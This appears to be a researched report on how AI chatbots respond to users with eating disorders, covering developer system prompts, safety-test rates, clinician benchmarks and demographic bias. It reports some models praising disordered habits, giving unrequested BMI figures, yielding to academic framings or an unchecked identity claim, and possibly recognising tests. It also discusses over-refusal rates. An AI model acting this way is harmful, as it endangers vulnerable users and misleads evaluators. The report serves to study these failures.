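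Still, 20 of the 25 women who rated the chatbot found it helpful or very helpful for their recovery. One, who had thought of bingeing and vomiting as ways to relieve stress, said the conversations made her realise that the bingeing and vomiting were affecting her relationships. The woman with anorexia whom WellnessBot praised for holding back also took its advice to talk to her husband, who then looked into hospital treatment. It reinforced her illness in one conversation and helped her get support in another, so a single good or bad answer would have been a poor guide to its overall effect.

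After the ten days, the women were more confident that treatment could help and less concerned about their illness. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that WellnessBot caused either change. Less concern may not be an improvement, because people with eating disorders may already underestimate how ill they are. Choi and colleagues recommend that such chatbots assist clinicians rather than work alone.

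### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes the main system prompt for its Claude apps, and its instructions about eating have become more specific. The May 2025 version, which the programmer Simon Willison examined, already told Claude not to encourage or facilitate unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise. In April 2026, Willison noted a new rule in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for nutrition, diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. Anthropic's reason is that such details could encourage disordered tendencies even if Claude meant them to support healthier goals.

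The same rule appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026). The Opus prompt also tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. Claude should try to address an ambiguous request before asking a question, and should ask no more than one question per reply. For the runner, this would favour giving her some useful advice before asking about her days off.

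The rule on disordered eating is clear about what Claude should leave out, but neither prompt defines the "signs" that trigger it. If Claude reads them broadly, a person with heart disease who feels guilty about a slice of cake could lose precise advice for the rest of the conversation. If it reads them narrowly, the rule may apply only after a disclosure, which many people at risk never make. For ambiguous cases, the only guidance in both prompts is that Claude "tries to ensure the person is happy" and approaching things in a healthy way.

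Taken literally, the ban on step-by-step plans would cover a schedule of regular meals, which is how one standard treatment for eating disorders begins. The ban also depends on signs of disordered eating, so it wouldn't clearly apply to someone who exercises compulsively but eats normally. The general instruction against facilitating unhealthy exercise would cover that person, but it doesn't specify what to withhold. Neither prompt's list of self-destructive behaviours includes overwork.

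Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act and why. Under it, Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. When wellbeing and autonomy conflict because someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It states that when a legal activity is likely to harm only the user, the model should generally help with the user's goal, help them make an informed decision and respect their choice.

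Running and fasting are legal and mainly endanger the person who does them, so both companies' principles seem to favour helping while being honest about the risks. That is reasonable for a healthy adult who wants to attempt an ultramarathon, but much less clearly right for someone whose illness is driving the request. Anthropic's rule about numbers addresses part of this problem by limiting one kind of help without ending the conversation.

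OpenAI applies different principles to users under 18. It wants its models to avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and it has told the models to take extra care with body image, disordered eating, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. These protections depend on the user's age, while Anthropic's rule depends on signs in the conversation. "Extra care" could mean anything from an added sentence to a refusal, so the model still has to judge how cautious to be.

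OpenAI also offers teen safety policies to outside developers, whose apps don't inherit ChatGPT's own instructions. Published rules can be incomplete. Willison concludes that important parts of the instructions in Claude's apps remain unpublished.

### When concern goes too far

An assistant can also respond too eagerly to a possible sign of illness, for example by diagnosing the user. If the runner says she panics when she misses a session, telling her "You have an exercise addiction" goes far beyond the evidence. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude not to name a mental health diagnosis that the user hasn't disclosed or raised. Claude can instead describe what the person is going through and suggest a professional.

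This restraint might delay treatment for someone who has never thought of their dieting as an illness, because the assistant doesn't tell them that their experiences can be signs of an eating disorder. Under Anthropic's rule, the user would have to bring up the possibility first. The rule is easier to defend when the assistant is guessing from one message than when someone describes many symptoms over a long conversation and asks what could be wrong.

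Guessing at causes is another mistake. If the assistant tells the runner that she trains every day because her parents neglected her, it is inventing an explanation, even if the explanation sounds perceptive. She might believe it, given how readily the women in Choi and colleagues' study trusted WellnessBot. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should not link someone's eating to a relationship, trauma or life event that the person hasn't mentioned. It can reflect what the person has said and ask what connections they see.

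Clinicians' wording isn't always safe for an assistant to use. Erwin's suggested reply about calories began, "It sounds like you're feeling uncertain about how to nourish yourself," which is a guess about the patient's feelings. A clinician who knows the patient can watch their reaction and withdraw the guess, but an assistant has only a line of text to judge from.

An assistant with information about a user's illness may also treat ordinary complaints as signs of it. One woman told WellnessBot that she was upset because her mother had been angry about a charity donation. The chatbot briefly expressed sympathy, then asked whether she had been purging. When another woman said she was tired, it reminded her that she tended to binge when tired. The researchers had designed it to look for each woman's warning signs, and some participants found the reminders useful. But a person who is trying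 to recover may also want to talk about a bad day without discussing food.

It is harder to judge whether an assistant should offer to be always available. Participants liked being able to talk to WellnessBot at any hour, and one compared it to a friend who was always waiting to comfort her. "I'm always here for you" may reassure someone who is alone at night, but it may also encourage them to rely on an assistant that can't eat with them, notice that they have lost weight or take them to a doctor.

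Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5 included rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to keep talking, and repeating that Claude was willing to talk. According to an AI-written summary that Willison published, the Fable 5.1 prompt dropped these rules. It keeps the rule against asking users to stay when they are ready to leave. Anthropic could produce the same restraint through training, so the change doesn't show that Claude now encourages dependence.

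One participant said that WellnessBot's availability kept her from losing touch with others when her symptoms made her avoid them, and made her more inclined to seek treatment. An assistant can aim for that effect by encouraging contact with other people. For example, it could ask the runner whether a friend would join her for dinner on her next rest day, instead of telling her to come back whenever she feels guilty.

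## What tests of current models have found

A rule such as Anthropic's ban on diet figures protects users only if the model follows it. In published tests, leading models nearly always avoid a harmful answer when a single message makes the danger clear. They do worse when the signs are subtle or spread across a conversation. There is the least evidence about requests that could as easily come from a healthy person as an ill one.

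### Anthropic's single-message tests

Anthropic reports its results in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model before release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short subsection on eating disorders. Anthropic made disordered eating a separate test set in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview.

The set's risky prompts include requests for calorie targets below safe levels and for ways to hide food restriction. Its benign prompts are general questions about nutrition, body image, and treatment for eating disorders. Anthropic runs both groups without a system prompt, as a developer would access the model through the API (the service for building Claude into other products), and again with the Claude.ai system prompt.

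The table shows the rates that Anthropic published in September 2026 in the card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Harmless rate, no system prompt | Harmless rate, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.89% | 99.67% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 5 | 97.07% | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.64% | 0% | 0% |

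The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's harmful answers from about one in 23 risky prompts to about one in 175. Across the four models, it removed between 83% and 89% of harmful answers, while over-refusal rose by at most 0.22 percentage points. Apps that other companies build on Claude start from the higher rate of harmful answers found without the system prompt, and Anthropic encourages their developers to add similar safeguards.

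Without the system prompt, the newest models do slightly worse than their predecessors. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers 4.31% of the time, about twice Fable 5's 2.12%, and the margins of error don't overlap. Anthropic's description of Fable 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 therefore seems generous, since Mythos 5 had the same score as Fable 5. In its online summary of model reports, Anthropic (2026) gives a similar drop in score, from 96.89% for Claude Opus 5 to 95.64% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Claude.ai, the difference between the two Opus models was small enough to be chance.

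One possible explanation is that training a model not to refuse harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer risky ones. But Fable 5 also refused no benign prompts without a system prompt, and it had the best harmless rate in the table.

Anthropic keeps updating the tests, so a model's score can change from one card to the next. In the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, the model's harmless rate was 97.99% without the system prompt and 99.80% with it, and its over-refusal rates were 0.06% and 0.21%. In the Sonnet 5 card a month later, Opus 4.8's harmless rates were 97.70% and 99.70%. Sonnet 5's were 97.10% and 99.55%, and its over-refusal rates were 0.09% and 0.31%.

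Only comparisons within one card mean much. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 was 0.60 points behind Opus 4.8 in a like-for-like comparison, but 0.89 points behind when each model's score was taken from its own card. Mythos Preview's score fell by 1.24 points between the same two cards, from 97.14% to 95.90%, which is about as large as the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

### What the over-refusal rates leave out

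The over-refusal rates are low, but the benign prompts are fairly easy. A harder test would include requests like a healthy runner asking for a strict plan with no exceptions.

The measure also counts only outright refusals. If Claude applies its rule about diet figures too broadly and leaves the sodium figures out of a heart patient's meal plan, the answer still counts as help.

Anthropic also tests ambiguous prompts, but it gives no rates for those about eating. It found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to pass judgement when a user shared a picture of their body, for example by commenting on whether the user's waist was slim enough for modelling. The Claude.ai system prompt reduced this tendency. Someone who already fears gaining weight could remember such a comment for months, even if a healthy person might only find it rude.

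### What reviewers noticed in longer conversations

Anthropic's policy experts read multi-turn test conversations about disordered eating and describe how each model differs from earlier ones. Anthropic doesn't publish a score for these conversations.

| Model | What improved | What got worse or remained a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | It gave fewer personal figures after a disclosure and was less likely to abandon a refusal when the user objected | Its answers were longer, and it sometimes invented a story about where a user's relationship with food came from |
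| Sonnet 5 | It made fewer promises to be always there | It calculated body mass index (BMI) and calorie needs slightly more often |
| Opus 5 | It more often suggested treatment resources suited to the user's pattern of eating | It gave calorie totals and BMI more often |
| Fable 5.1 | It gave fewer figures to users who described binge eating or purging | It still calculated figures for users who described restriction |
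| Opus 5.5 | Its answers were shorter and warmer, with fewer figures and fewer unfounded claims about the user | It was readier to judge users' bodies in pictures |

Anthropic found that Opus 5 usually calculated the unwanted figures, such as BMI, to convince users that they were eating dangerously little, and Fable 5.1 mostly did so to persuade users to eat more. This attempt to help might work on a healthy person who had misjudged how much food they need, but a person with anorexia may treat their BMI as a score to lower, so specialists advise against giving it.

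As Anthropic points out, the figures add little to what anyone can get from an online calculator, but the user in these conversations hadn't asked for a calculation. Claude can convey the danger without one, for instance by explaining that fainting may mean the body isn't getting enough food.

The problem also varies between models. Figures became less common in Opus 4.8, more common in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and less common again in Opus 5.5, so a developer can't assume that a new model will keep the last one's improvements. Anthropic writes that the system prompt reduced or partly reduced most of these behaviours, but it gives no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

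The system prompt can also correct outdated information. It directs Claude to refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association helpline, which has closed. Without this instruction, a model that had learned only the old number might give it to someone seeking help.

### How much single-message scores could overstate safety

Anthropic tests its models on both single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Fable 5.1 did worse on the conversations. Without a system prompt, it gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of risky single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. On Claude.ai, the figures were 100% and 94%.

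The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation explain only a small part of the gap. If each answer independently had a 99.30% chance of being acceptable, a model would get through ten answers without a failure 93% of the time (0.993^10). The rest of the gap must come from harder conversations, a stricter standard or answers that become less reliable as the conversation goes on.

The same calculation with Fable 5.1's rates for disordered eating gives 64% without a system prompt and 94% with one. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because few real conversations consist of ten risky requests, and a model that handles the first one badly will often handle the next one badly too. But they show that a harmless rate of about 96% is less reassuring for someone who talks to an assistant about food every day than for someone who asks one question.

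### Framings that make a harmful request look legitimate

Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. In tests about violent extremism, Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

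A claim about identity can hide harm in a similar way. In one child safety test of Opus 4.8, an adult asked about setting up encrypted messaging with a minor, and the model warned against keeping the messages secret from her parents. The user then claimed to be her parent. The model accepted this without checking it against the earlier messages and explained how to change the parental controls.

Someone who says a doctor has approved a very restrictive diet is making the same kind of unchecked claim. But none of these examples concerns food, and models may handle food differently. In conversations about disordered eating, Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor at standing by a refusal.

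Harmful requests framed as socially approved goals may be harder for a model to refuse than those with an academic excuse, because a user who wants to eat clean offers no justification that the model could learn to treat as a warning sign.

### mPACT: clinicians play the patient

Mpathic, which tests how models handle subtle signs of eating disorders, released a set of benchmarks called mPACT in May 2026. The first three cover suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. According to Axios, the company evaluated six major models on conversations about suicide and eating disorders.

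Mpathic reports in its announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), that licensed clinicians wrote the test scenarios, which contain both open and subtle signs of risk. Clinicians held the conversations with the models, and trained clinicians scored the answers. They could mark an answer as both helpful and harmful, and the final score gives more weight to higher-risk scenarios.

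All the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. GeekWire reports that their eating disorder scores clustered around a neutral baseline, which presumably means that helpful and harmful behaviour roughly balanced out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to clinical standards and had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in high-risk scenarios than in those with subtle signs. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information.

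In one conversation, a user mentioned in passing that she was misusing a medicine in a way that suggests disordered eating. The model called the idea clever and asked which brand she used. In another conversation, a model gave detailed advice on hiding a symptom. The first mistake is more relevant to socially endorsed requests because the user presented the habit as an ordinary part of a healthy routine and the model accepted that description.

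Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of Mpathic, told Axios that a model trying to be helpful tends to agree with the user. This fits the praise in the first example, though the benchmark doesn't distinguish between a model being agreeable and one failing to recognise the sign.

The announcement ranks some of the models but gives no scores for the eating disorder test, so readers can't tell how far apart the models were. It also doesn't describe any conversations in which clinicians played healthy dieters. If the test included none, a model that treated every dieter as ill might have done well.

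Mpathic may have tested models made by its own clients, though it says it applies the same standards to clients and non-clients. The announcement includes an endorsement from Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who co-authored Wang and colleagues' tests, so agreement between the two projects is slightly less independent than it appears.

### Teenage personas and real forum posts

Earlier tests help show which mistakes have persisted, but not how often current models make them. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked several AI tools for content that promotes eating disorders and judged 41% of the responses harmful. The prompts asked openly for harmful material, and some of those given to chatbots included jailbreaks.

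A British study used personas closer to ordinary users. For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025), Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues invented ten children aged 10 to 15 and wrote a script for each. Some were only curious, for example about what "obese" means or whether to diet because their friends did. Others were upset about a comment on their weight or unhappy with how they looked. Two had been told they were underweight but wanted to lose weight quickly and secretly. The researchers checked that the wording was simple enough for a child and revised the scripts with people who had experienced eating disorders.

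The researchers ran each script once through ChatGPT 3.5 and once through Claude Instant, in December 2023 and January 2024, and looked for themes in the 20 conversations. Both chatbots were friendly, discouraged drastic dieting and suggested talking to trusted adults or health professionals. But they didn't ask for more information before giving advice, and they didn't point the children to regulated sources such as Britain's National Health Service.

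The chatbots also added their own judgments about what was good for the child. When a child asked about losing weight, they turned the question into one about healthy habits, but their advice was still largely about controlling weight. They told a child wondering whether to diet that moving more would help offset the calories in food. Claude Instant advised one of the two secretive personas to tell their parents honestly how certain foods made them feel, although the persona was scripted to distrust those parents.

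These models are now about three years old, and Sheen and colleagues ran each script only once, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was typical or due to chance. Their design is still useful because it tested the same two systems with scripts portraying curious, worried and possibly ill children, a range few later tests cover.

*Generative AI for eating disorders* (2025) tested four models on 3,634 real Reddit posts about eating disorders, rather than scripted prompts, and compared their replies with those of an online support community. All four models produced some harmful content. The problems included reinforcing disordered behaviour, favouring weight loss, missing emotional cues and giving health advice that was too general for the person.

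Every model failed at least once, but that is weak evidence on its own. Even a model that answered harmlessly 97% of the time would be expected to give about 109 harmful answers to that many posts. The kinds of failure, such as favouring weight loss and missing emotional cues, are more informative because clinicians still describe these mistakes.

### Why high scores and poor ratings can both be true

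Anthropic's harmless rates and Mpathic's ratings seem to contradict each other, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Anthropic's single-message test | mPACT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One message at a time, often with an explicit danger | Conversations with both open and subtle signs |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | Clinicians |
| Models | Claude models from 2026 | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
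| A good answer | Does not assist or reinforce the harm | Detects the problem, interprets it correctly and offers suitable support |

Suppose a woman writes that she has finally managed to give up lunch and wants to stay sharp in afternoon meetings. An assistant recommends daylight, a short walk and doing her hardest task in the morning. A grader looking for harmful instructions might pass this answer, because none of the advice is dangerous. A clinician would probably mark it down for ignoring the skipped lunches, and more heavily if the woman had said two messages earlier that she felt faint.

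This difference in standards probably explains much of the gap. But some of it must come from the prompts or the models, because Mpathic found that models did worse on eating disorders both at avoiding harmful answers and at giving good support.

The age of the models is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the two results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.07% in Anthropic's test without a system prompt. Its direct predecessor did best in mPACT, but clinicians still rated it near neutral. Performance may have improved a lot between the two versions, but mPACT's subtler prompts and stricter standard are a simpler explanation.

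Clinical ratings can also be too strict, as some ratings of everyday food advice in the study by Pucci and colleagues arguably were.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same conversations and having both sets of graders score every answer independently. If clinicians failed many answers that the developer's graders passed, the main difference would be the grading standard. If both sets of graders failed many answers, the single-message prompts would be too easy. Including healthy users would also show whether models that satisfy clinicians do so by becoming suspicious of everyone.

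### Whether simulated patients are realistic enough

Most tests of longer conversations rely on a person or a model playing the part of someone who is ill. In Anthropic's scored multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's personality, objectives and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 then writes that user's messages. This works well for a user with a plan, such as someone building a network of fake accounts. It works less well for a woman with ego-syntonic anorexia, who has no tactics because she thinks she is getting healthier. A model told to act out a hidden eating disorder may give hints that she never would.

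Simulated patients may also give in too easily. Language models tend to be agreeable, so one playing a patient who is terrified of gaining weight might accept a bowl of pasta after two kind messages. The assistant would then get credit for changing the patient's mind, though few real patients would be persuaded so easily.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) study persona stability, meaning whether a simulated patient keeps the same psychological profile within and across conversations. They based personas on five published case descriptions and used the EDE-Q, the longer eating disorder questionnaire, for which they knew the correct results. They then compared the personas' own answers with ratings by independent observers. A persona that reports severe symptoms on the questionnaire but talks like a relaxed dieter would fail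 on the observers' ratings.

Stability is necessary but doesn't make a patient realistic, because a caricature can also be perfectly consistent. The EDE-Q also measures how severe someone's symptoms are, not how they talk about them. Two people with the same score could write very different messages. One might confess that she is afraid to eat, while the other might ask for a more disciplined meal plan, which is much harder for an assistant to handle.

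Clinicians who play patients can draw on people they have treated and respond naturally to whatever the model writes. But they are most familiar with people who reached treatment, and those who have never seen their dieting as an illness may sound different.

A clinician who writes or grades a scenario also usually knows that the character is ill. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, said that people reveal risk through subtle behaviour that is "obvious to human clinicians." It might be less obvious to a clinician who read a hundred diet conversations, most of them from healthy people, without being told who was ill. Nobody knows what level of detection it is fair to expect from a model until someone measures how well clinicians do at that task.

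Forum posts avoid the problem of acting, but the people who wrote them, like those in the eRisk tests, weren't writing to an assistant and can't answer its questions.

Models may also recognise that a conversation is a test. In its assessment of Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported some concerning signs of this, though it seemed to affect behaviour only modestly. If models can tell artificial patients from real ones, they may be more careful with the artificial ones, and the results would then overstate how careful they are with real patients.

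Current simulated patients are realistic enough for finding failures, because a model that praises a symptom has made a mistake whether a patient, a psychologist or another model typed the message. They are much less dependable for estimating how often assistants harm real users, because the result depends on how openly the simulated patient reveals the problem.

Developers could check how closely simulated patients resemble real ones by using conversations that people with eating disorders agreed to share. They could ask clinicians to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones, and see whether the models that do best with simulated patients also do best with real ones. Simulated healthy dieters, athletes and overworked employees would need the same checks before anyone could use them to measure false alarms or to test requests about training and work.

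## Which users are missed

A model can answer nearly all risky prompts safely and still fail one group of users far more often than others. Wang and colleagues tested for this by asking models the same questions while varying what the user said about themselves. The models were more careful with very thin users than with heavier ones.

### Ninety-seven questions, sixteen profiles

Wang and colleagues drew 100 requests for help at random from an eating disorder forum and dropped three that were very short. They sent each remaining request to three open-weight models (Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B), once alone and once with each of 16 short user profiles.

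The profiles imitated those in pro-anorexia communities on X. Most of the text was small talk about pets, bands or games. A script added two of three facts: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index, or BMI (low or high). Users who gave their BMI also gave a lower target BMI. About 70% of the profiles contained signs of an eating disorder, such as a statement that the user was relapsing.

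Claude then graded each answer as low, medium or high risk in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories of harm. A low-risk grade earned two points, a medium-risk grade one and a high-risk grade none. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the maximum 14 points, so an answer with five low-risk and two medium-risk grades would score 86%.

With a profile, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without one, high-risk answers were about twice as common. The models refused only 0.04% of the time, so nearly all the differences come from the content of their answers.

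| Comparison | Difference in safety score |
|---|---|
| Any profile, compared with none | 6 to 8 points higher |
| Profile that signals an eating disorder, compared with none | 10 to 14 points higher |
| Low BMI, compared with high BMI | About 15 points higher in Gemma and GLM, 25 in Qwen |
| Female, compared with male | Mostly less than 5 points higher |
| White, compared with Black or Asian | Mostly less than 5 points higher |

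A gap of 15 points is about as large as the drop in an answer's score when its grade in one category falls from low risk to high risk. The gender and race gaps usually amount to less than one point out of 14, but nearly all are in the same direction. Scores for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly.

Disclosure seems to account for the whole benefit of a profile. If 70% of profiles raised the score by 10 to 14 points, they alone would raise the average by 7 to 10 points, but it rose by only 6 to 8. The other profiles probably added nothing and may have made the answers slightly worse. People who don't think they are ill would miss most of this extra protection.

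Disclosure lowered the models' scores in one category, which covers answers that repeat narrow views of eating disorders. The models became more cautious but often did not challenge misconceptions in the question, such as the belief that only very thin people are really ill.

### How far to trust the scores

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to recognise vulnerability from a question alone. This is reasonable, since every question came from an eating disorder forum and many contained its jargon. But the grader saw the title of each forum post as well as the text, while the models saw only the text, so some of the missed cues may have been only in the title.

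The grading standard also changed with the user's profile. General diet advice with standard figures could count as medium risk for a user who had shown no sign of illness but as high risk for one who had. Scores rose by 10 to 14 points even though disclosure made the test harder, so the models' behaviour may have improved by more than that.

A clinician checked the grader, Claude, by independently rating 90 answers to questions sent without a profile. Claude gave the same grade as the clinician 74% of the time, underrated the risk 18% of the time and overrated it 7% of the time, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high. Claude underrated risk most often (25%) in the category of helping users hide symptoms, where the models had appeared safest. However, the clinician read the answers without the original posts, which could explain some of the disagreement.

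Nobody checked whether Claude graded answers to thin and heavy users by the same standard. If its grading reflects the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin people, it would tend to rate the same advice as less risky for a heavier user, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

The test covered only first answers. Wang and colleagues tried longer conversations with simulated users, but these drifted from the original questions. The results also come from three open-weight models, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in the leading commercial assistants.

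### Is extra caution at low BMI bias or sound inference?

Wanting to lose weight is a possible symptom of anorexia in a very thin person, but not in most heavier people. The profiles also had different goals. Every low-BMI user wanted to become even more underweight, while every high-BMI user had a goal weight above the underweight range. A doctor would oppose the first goal and might support the second, so part of the gap is a sensible response to a more dangerous request.

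But body size should matter much less once a user has disclosed an eating disorder. Suppose half of the very thin people who ask for help losing weight have an eating disorder, compared with 5% of the heavier ones. If people who have one are 200 times as likely as others to say that they are relapsing, that statement raises the probability of an eating disorder to 99.5% for a very thin user and 91% for a heavier one, so both need a careful answer.

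The models almost certainly took less care with heavier users even after those users disclosed an eating disorder. Wang and colleagues don't report the BMI gap separately for this group, but if it were zero, the other 30% of profiles would need a gap of about 50 points to produce an average of 15, and about 83 points to produce Qwen's average of 25.

Research on atypical anorexia nervosa weakens one possible defence of this, that thin patients are in more physical danger. *Medical complications and management of atypical anorexia nervosa* (Vo and Golden, 2022) describes people with this diagnosis as meeting all the criteria for anorexia except that their weight is still normal or above despite significant weight loss.

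*Medical instability in typical and atypical adolescent anorexia nervosa* (Brennan, Illingworth and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies with 2,331 participants, mostly adolescent girls. Between 29% and 42% were medically unstable enough to need hospital care without being underweight. Signs of instability include a very slow heartbeat, low blood pressure and low body temperature. Pooled data from three of the studies showed no significant difference in heart rate or temperature between underweight patients and the others.

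Low weight does add some danger. The underweight patients had lower blood pressure, and the most severely underweight were more likely to have low phosphate, which can be dangerous when a starved person starts eating again. *A Weight‐Inclusive Approach to Restrictive Eating Disorders* goes too far in citing this review as evidence that rapid weight loss, "as opposed to overall weight", predicts medical instability, because both matter.

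These studies also drew their patients from hospitals and specialist clinics. Heavier patients may have had to be especially ill before anyone referred them, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a heavier person who asks a chatbot about dieting is in danger.

*Comparison of clinical presentation and treatment response among youth* (Urban, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that three to four times as many people have atypical anorexia at some point in their lives as have typical anorexia. The ratio depends on the definition used. When Urban and colleagues applied four common definitions to 1,438 young patients, the share with the atypical form ranged from 20% to 81%, and more than half of the patients changed diagnosis depending on the definition. Symptoms in the atypical group were similar to those in the typical group, or slightly worse.

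Extra caution with very thin users is therefore sound, and heavier users who show the same signs need it too. However, Tsompanaki and colleagues found that disordered eating usually improved during weight-loss programmes, and they argue that screening everyone for eating disorders first isn't essential and could delay access to help. Their evidence comes from structured programmes, but it is a good reason not to treat a high BMI in itself as a warning sign.

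### Race and gender in matched case descriptions

Gaps by race can be much larger when a model has to name an illness. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,152 case descriptions and asked for a single diagnosis per case. Matched pairs described the symptoms in identical words and differed in only one detail about the patient, such as race, gender or income.

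Half of the patient descriptions showed clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous half, they diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients. They diagnosed depression in 71% of Latino patients and 62% of Black patients, but only 25% of White patients.

The models were wrong to give different diagnoses for the same symptoms because the patient's race changed, but these figures don't show that they missed anorexia in Black and Latino patients. In the ambiguous example that McCalla and colleagues print, the patient has little appetite, seems emotionally flat and denies being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression would be a defensible diagnosis.

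Men received an anorexia diagnosis more often than women (30% against 18%), and Asian patients more often than White ones. The stereotype of the thin White woman doesn't explain these results well. Wang and colleagues found safer answers for women and White users, so a developer who corrected for the stereotype in one task could make the other worse. Some gaps appear only for combinations of characteristics. Latino men received an anorexia diagnosis in 7 of 720 cases, compared with 99 of 720 for Latina women, even though men in every other racial group received it more often than women. Wang and colleagues could have missed a pattern like this because they compared one characteristic at a time.

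The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and forcing them to choose one diagnosis may have exaggerated the differences. McCalla and colleagues also left out BMI, so they can't confirm the largest gap Wang and colleagues found. But their results suggest that assumptions about a patient matter most when the symptoms are unclear. A request for a stricter diet usually contains far less information than a case description, so the same assumptions could influence an assistant's answer.

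The safety of the older models that Pucci and colleagues tested also varied with the user's stated gender, and smaller or more marginalised groups fared worse.

### Men and muscle

The small gender gap in Wang and colleagues' test probably understates the problem for men. The questions came from a forum where people mostly worry about being thin, and the male profiles only added a label such as "he/him". The test therefore didn't measure how models respond to the questions that men with eating disorders tend to ask.

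A user with an eating disorder may ask about muscle. *Eating Disorders in Boys and Men* (Paslakis, 2026) reports that up to one in four clinical cases of eating disorders is in a boy or man. Men are more likely than women to combine heavy weight training with rigid high-protein diets, and then restrict food or fast to lose fat. Their weight may be normal or high, so BMI is of little help in identifying the disorder, and other people often mistake the habits for health or discipline. The usual questionnaires can also miss these men because researchers developed them for women.

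*Investigating the structure of disordered eating symptoms in adult men* found that concern about muscularity was central to men's symptoms, but that muscle-building behaviours were best seen as part of a broader group of dieting and body-shaping habits. An assistant could therefore look for rigid rules and distress about breaking them in a request for help building muscle, as it would in a request for help losing weight.

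Waiting for users to disclose an eating disorder may work especially badly for men. Paslakis describes research in which men with more severe symptoms were generally more willing to seek help, but less so if they believed that eating disorders are a women's illness. A man who believes this may have serious symptoms and still describe them to an assistant as a training problem.

### Why praise hides illness in larger bodies

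Relatives may well worry when a thin teenager stops eating lunch and loses weight, but they may congratulate a heavier teenager who does the same. *Toward Weight-Inclusive Family-Based Treatment* (Nicula, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes families who were advised to help a child lose weight and then told that the same child needed to gain it.

Experiments that keep the symptoms identical show the same difference in judgement. In *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* (Gullo, Brand and colleagues, 2025), 272 US adults read about a woman with symptoms of anorexia, and only her weight and race varied. Readers rated the seriousness of her problems at about 6.1 out of 7 when she was underweight and 5.6 when she was described as obese. Her race alone made no significant difference. The gap is modest, but the readers had a description of her symptoms, which friends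 usually don't have.

Professionals can make the same mistake. *Weight bias in mental health settings* (Philip, Standen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 studies, found that mental health professionals generally judged heavier clients to be more unwell than thinner ones. For restrictive eating disorders, however, they rated heavier clients as less severely ill and recommended less intensive treatment.

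Some patients receive treatment that reinforces the illness. Gullo and colleagues cite a small study of 61 women with eating disorders, most of them not White, in which about two thirds of those who sought treatment were prescribed weight-loss treatment. *Reflections on Using the Eating Disorders Examination to Assess Eating Disorder Pathology* describes heavier men whose healthcare providers had prescribed weight-loss diets or drugs without recognising their disordered eating.

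Social approval and the stereotype therefore tend to hide illness in the same people. Approval makes the weight loss seem harmless, and the stereotype makes illness seem unlikely. The overlap may extend beyond body size, since *Baseline presentation of atypical anorexia nervosa in Singaporean adolescents* cites research suggesting that atypical anorexia may be more common among males and people who aren't White.

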